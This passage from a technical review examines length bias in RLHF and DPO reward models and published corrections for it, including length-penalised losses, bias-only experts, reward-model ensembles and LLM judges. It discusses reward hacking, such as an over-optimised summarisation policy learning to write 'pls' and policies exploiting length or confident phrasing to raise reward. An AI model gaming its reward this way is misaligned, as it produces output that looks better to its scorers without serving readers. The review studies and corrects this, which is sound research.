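| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With mismatched answers added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was less accurate than always choosing the longer answer, and it had learned almost nothing without length as a cue. Balancing worked well on Stack, where the resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the starting model's, and the simulated annotators preferred them to normal RLHF's 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation, and the policy lost to normal RLHF.

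Adding mismatched answers roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT without reducing accuracy. The WebGPT policy's answers then averaged 139 tokens instead of 230, and the judges liked them about as much (49%). The same change did not shorten answers on Stack and lengthened them on RLCD, so lowering the correlation did not reliably shorten answers.

Singhal and colleagues also changed the reinforcement learning itself. They strengthened the KL penalty, skipped answers above a maximum length, subtracted a penalty for length, and rescaled the rewards using their recent average and spread. Rescaling worked best on WebGPT, where it cut the average answer length from 230 to 128 tokens with a win rate of 49% against normal RLHF. In several cases, skipping or penalising long answers stopped the reward from rising. Whenever training succeeded with one of these changes, the answers were still longer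 than the starting model's.

### Giving length its own term

Another approach is to add a term to the pairwise loss that accounts for length, so that the model has less reason to learn it. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, did this for DPO and tested it on TL;DR. They began by subtracting α·|y| from the reward, where |y| is the number of tokens in summary y. The best policy for the new objective is

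π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( (r(x, y) − α|y|)/β )

Solving for r, as in the derivation of ordinary DPO, gives β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + α|y|, plus a term that cancels in comparisons. The loss becomes

loss = −log σ( β log[π(preferred|x)/π₀(preferred|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x)/π₀(rejected|x)] + α(|preferred| − |rejected|) )

The new term makes the policy learn more from pairs in which the annotator preferred the shorter summary, a choice that length bias would not predict. The strength of each update is one minus the value of σ. With α = 0.05, if the preferred summary is 20 tokens longer, the quantity inside σ starts at 1 instead of 0, so the strength falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If the preferred summary is 20 tokens shorter, the strength rises to 0.73.

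In the TL;DR comparisons, preferred summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2. Ordinary DPO learned from this small difference to write texts about twice as long on average. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with the length term wrote summaries only slightly longer than those of the supervised model it started from.

Park and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries of 256 posts with the summaries that annotators had preferred. Adding the length term lowered the win rate slightly, but the fall was not statistically significant. They also compared policies whose summaries had the same average length, achieved either with the length term or with a much stronger KL penalty. The length term gave a win rate close to 15% better. It leaves the policy freer to improve in other ways, because a strong KL penalty restrains everything the policy might learn, including length.

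GPT-4 may have undervalued the shorter summaries because Park and colleagues gave it the original version of a question that Rafailov and colleagues had reworded. The original doesn't mention concision and favours long summaries. Human readers might have seen no loss from the length term, but Park and colleagues did not have people judge the summaries.

One of Park and colleagues' examples shows how a longer summary can be worse. A 40-year-old woman, married for 17 years, writes that her husband refuses to go on date nights. Ordinary DPO's summary attributes this to "my boyfriend of two years", then repeats the complaint with the same error. The length-corrected summary refers to her husband and is less than half as long. Park and colleagues selected their examples to show the correction succeeding, so this one is not evidence of how often ordinary DPO makes such mistakes.

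The trained policies' implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the existing comparisons, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on summaries and replies that the policies themselves wrote. A check on the existing comparisons would therefore have missed the link to length.

#### A second model to absorb the bias

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, let a second reward model learn the length term instead of fixing it by hand. The main model has 7 billion parameters. The other, which they call the bias-only expert, has 560 million and a higher learning rate, since small models that learn fast tend to pick up simple patterns. They also add random noise to its input to obscure the meaning of the words. In simplified form, the loss is

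loss = −log σ( difference in main scores + difference in bias-only scores )

When the bias-only expert already predicts the annotator's choice, the main model learns little from the pair. After training, Shen and colleagues discard the bias-only expert and reward the policy using only the main model.

One study tested a correction for length bias in RLHF on conversations from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless replies. For a policy based on Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, ordinary RLHF raised the average length from 513 to 689 (the paper does not define the unit), and the corrected method raised it to 586. Human evaluators gave the corrected policy a score of 57.5% against ordinary RLHF, with ties counting as half. For two other starting models, ordinary RLHF added much less length, and the correction removed about half of the increase.

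The method does not force the bias-only expert to learn only length. In a test of different model sizes, the expert predicted annotators' choices almost as well as the main model did, with 66.7% accuracy against 67.5% at the largest size. Length alone is unlikely to have predicted so many choices in this collection, where preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The bias-only expert had probably also learned some genuine signs of quality, which would make the main model less likely to learn them.

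Shen and colleagues did not apply this correction to summaries. Their only experiment on TL;DR compared ordinary RLHF with and without the KL penalty. Summaries averaged 51 tokens with the penalty (β = 0.05) and 220 without it, which is more than four times the length of the longest reference summaries OpenAI had kept. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the shorter summaries won 58% to 42%.

### Averaging several reward models

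Developers can also train several reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starting points, and reward the policy with their average score. Suppose reward model i's error in predicting annotators' preferences is s + eᵢ, where s is common to all the models and eᵢ is specific to model i. If the eᵢ are independent, with mean zero and variance v, averaging k models reduces the variance of this second part to v/k but leaves s unchanged.

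In the following invented example, three reward models score two bad summaries relative to a good, concise one. A positive number means the model scores the bad summary higher than the good one.

| Bad summary | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled plea for help | +2.0 | −1.2 | −1.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Accurate but padded | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.3 |

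A policy trained on model 1 alone would learn to write garbled pleas, much as OpenAI's over-optimised policy learned to write "pls". Averaging the three scores prevents this, and taking the lowest score, a more cautious rule, penalises the garbled summary even more. But both rules still reward padding because all three models score it highly. Their scores are also too similar for disagreement between them to serve as a warning.

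The reward models in an ensemble probably share a length bias, since they all learn from the same pairs. If a few easy pairs lead one model to favour long text, as Singhal and colleagues suspect, they will probably have the same effect on the others. Averaging would not remove any bias in the annotators' own choices either. Park and colleagues note that methods based on disagreement between reward models do not specifically address length. According to the subtitle of *Helping or Herding?*, a 2024 paper by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues that Lamparth and colleagues cite, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking in general.

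### When a length penalty changes something else

Lamparth and colleagues' theory of reward bias substitution predicts that a policy prevented from using one rewarded feature may shift towards others. To test this, they trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, subtracting λ from the reward for every 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each value of λ (0, 4 and 8).

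| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The model became more confident as its trivia accuracy fell. Neither its accuracy on multiple-choice questions nor a measure of sycophancy showed a statistically significant change. Policies trained without the length penalty kept the starting model's confidence and trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes, rather than RLHF in general.

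Lamparth and colleagues explain the rise in confidence by noting that hedges add length, and that reward models tend to score confident text higher anyway. The fall in accuracy may have a simpler cause. A policy penalised for length may leave out reasoning that would have helped it reach the right answer, even if training doesn't reward confidence. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do harm, but its penalties were fixed in advance and may have been larger than the reward model's actual bias, so it doesn't show that a penalty matched to that bias would do the same.

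Nobody has run this test on summaries. The closest result comes from the entailment reward, which made summaries more accurate but also shorter and sometimes vaguer. A length penalty could plausibly make a summariser of medical research drop "may" or "in this sample", which would make the summary more misleading.

#### Corrections that pass one test and fail another

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections on five reward models, this time using best-of-N sampling. One, by Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), estimates the typical reward at each length from a smooth curve and subtracts it. On a set of general instructions, this reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

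That correlation pools answers to all the instructions, but best-of-N sampling compares answers to the same instruction. After the correction, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers to the same instruction, and for three of them this bias was larger than the original one. On a set of mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction, and the same four did so more strongly than before. Length-adjusted win rates fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points in one case.

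A pooled correction can fail on summaries for the same reason. Suppose complicated posts tend to have long summaries that also earn high rewards. Reward will then rise with length across all posts, even if annotators are indifferent to length when they compare two summaries of the same post. Subtracting the overall trend would teach the policy to write summaries that are too short. The losses of Park and colleagues and of Shen and colleagues avoid this mistake because they compare only texts written for the same source.

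Of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, none had enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five reduced quality in at least one setting, counting Lamparth and colleagues' own re-tests. The papers on twelve others reported better output from the trained policy but did not check whether unrelated biases had grown. The papers on the remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the policy's quality. None of the papers measured the policy's confidence.

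Lamparth and colleagues recommend that researchers train policies from at least two starting models and track length, confidence and sycophancy together. Their data suggest that sycophancy should be tracked because a length penalty might favour it. Among 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not.

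#### Removing many features at once

Some methods try to remove all irrelevant features at once, to keep the reward model from replacing length with another accidental cue. The information bottleneck of Miao and colleagues discards whatever doesn't help predict annotators' choices. Yang and colleagues try to separate the properties that drive human judgement from those that merely accompany it.

But both use annotators' judgement to define what is relevant, so they can reduce the reward model's errors about preferences (r − u) but not the annotators' own errors (u − q). A correction for length can reduce u − q because the developers, not the annotators, decide that the model should reward length less. However, such a correction covers only the features the developers thought of. For methods that target a list of features, Lamparth and colleagues recommend claiming only that no substitution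 occurred among the features measured.

### How much length to remove

Longer summaries are sometimes better, and Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length can be legitimate if it reflects more information. A correction that removes the whole effect of length may therefore remove some quality too.

In the worked example, length and quality have a correlation of 0.5, and annotators' preference rises by 0.45 for each standard deviation of length. Of this, 0.3 comes from their bias towards length and 0.15 from longer summaries being better on average. The table compares three corrections at β = 0.2, assuming that added length does not itself make a summary worse for the reader.

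| Subtracted per unit of length | Rise in length (standard deviations) | Rise in quality | KL divergence (nats) | Quality gain minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 2.25 | 0.68 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 0.3 (the bias only) | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 0.23 |
| 0.45 (the whole association) | 0 | 0.34 | 0.8 | 0.17 |

Removing the whole association improves quality by a quarter less than removing only the bias, even though it keeps length constant. With these numbers, if all three policies had the same KL divergence, full correction would improve quality by the same amount as no correction, 13% less than removing only the bias. Full correction would look better if readers disliked length for its own sake.

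Developers can learn the total of 0.45 from the annotators' comparisons, but not how it divides into 0.3 and 0.15. To find the best correction, Lamparth and colleagues suggest removing different fractions of the feature's effect and measuring the trained policy's quality each time. If a partial correction helps but a full one does harm, the full one was too strong. If every fraction does harm, the feature was carrying information that the reward needed. The test requires a measure of quality that doesn't share the annotators' bias, which developers usually lack.

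The correction can also be much larger than the preference it is meant to cancel. In one set of TL;DR experiments, Park and colleagues subtracted 0.05 per token. The annotators' whole preference for length was about 0.014 per token, according to a rough calculation from the average lengths of preferred and rejected summaries and the spread around them. (This assumes that the two lengths in a pair are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be 0.028.) In theory, such a strong penalty should have made the summaries shorter than the starting model's, but they were still slightly longer. The annotators' preference for length therefore can't fully explain why the policy's summaries grew. Much of the growth probably came from how the implied reward behaved on new text, where Park and colleagues had found that it depended heavily on length.

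### Language models as judges and annotators

Language models supplied nearly all the win rates for these corrections. If these models favour length more than people do, they will underrate a successful correction.

There is some evidence that language models used as judges favour longer answers. Park and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-4 compared 13-billion-parameter models with an OpenAI model. The models' win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in their answers. But better models may also write fuller answers, so this correlation across models does not show that GPT-4 would choose the longer of two equally good answers.

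Tests that varied length more directly gave mixed results. When Singhal and colleagues selected the longest of eight samples, the simulated annotators clearly preferred it only on Stack. On TL;DR, GPT-4 preferred Shen and colleagues' 51-token summaries to the 220-token ones, though removing the KL penalty had probably damaged the longer summaries in other ways too.

Shen and colleagues also had people and models judge the same systems. The table gives the scores of their corrected policy against three alternatives.

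| Compared with | People | AlpacaFarm | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 57.5% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Supervised starting model | 54.2% | 59.4% | 56.4% |
| Replies that annotators had preferred | 67.7% | 74.4% | 75.3% |

Ordinary RLHF produced the longest replies, yet the model judges favoured the shorter, corrected ones slightly more than people did. A simple preference for length would have led to the opposite result. The differences in the first two rows are small, and Shen and colleagues say they used only a limited number of examples for the human evaluation. The largest gap is in the last row, where the model judges favoured machine-written replies more than people did.

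When models also supply the training labels, any bias they have enters the reward. RLCD was the only one of Singhal and colleagues' three settings that used machine-made preferences. It was also the one where the longer reply won most often (63.1% of pairs) and where balancing failed to remove the correlation with length. The settings differ in too many ways to attribute these results to the labels alone, but replacing human annotators with a model evidently did not remove the length bias.

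Using language models both to label preferences and to evaluate the policy can also recreate a problem from OpenAI's first summarisation study, in which annotators from the same pool did both jobs. Park and colleagues ran a small experiment with general instructions, using preferences from a GPT model. Training on these preferences raised a 2.7-billion-parameter model's score on MT-Bench, a test marked by a language model, from 5.92 to 6.48 out of 10, while its answers grew from 252 to 276 tokens. With a length correction, it scored 6.50 at 269 tokens. The correction therefore didn't lower the score, but if the labelling and marking models have the same biases, answers that fit those biases will score higher even if they are no better.

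Lamparth and colleagues advise choosing a judge whose instructions differ from those used to produce the reward. They also warn against assuming that a correction fitted to human preferences will work on machine preferences, or the reverse, because length may correlate with different features in each. Developers would therefore need to retest a length correction that works on a language model's labels before applying it to OpenAI's human comparisons.
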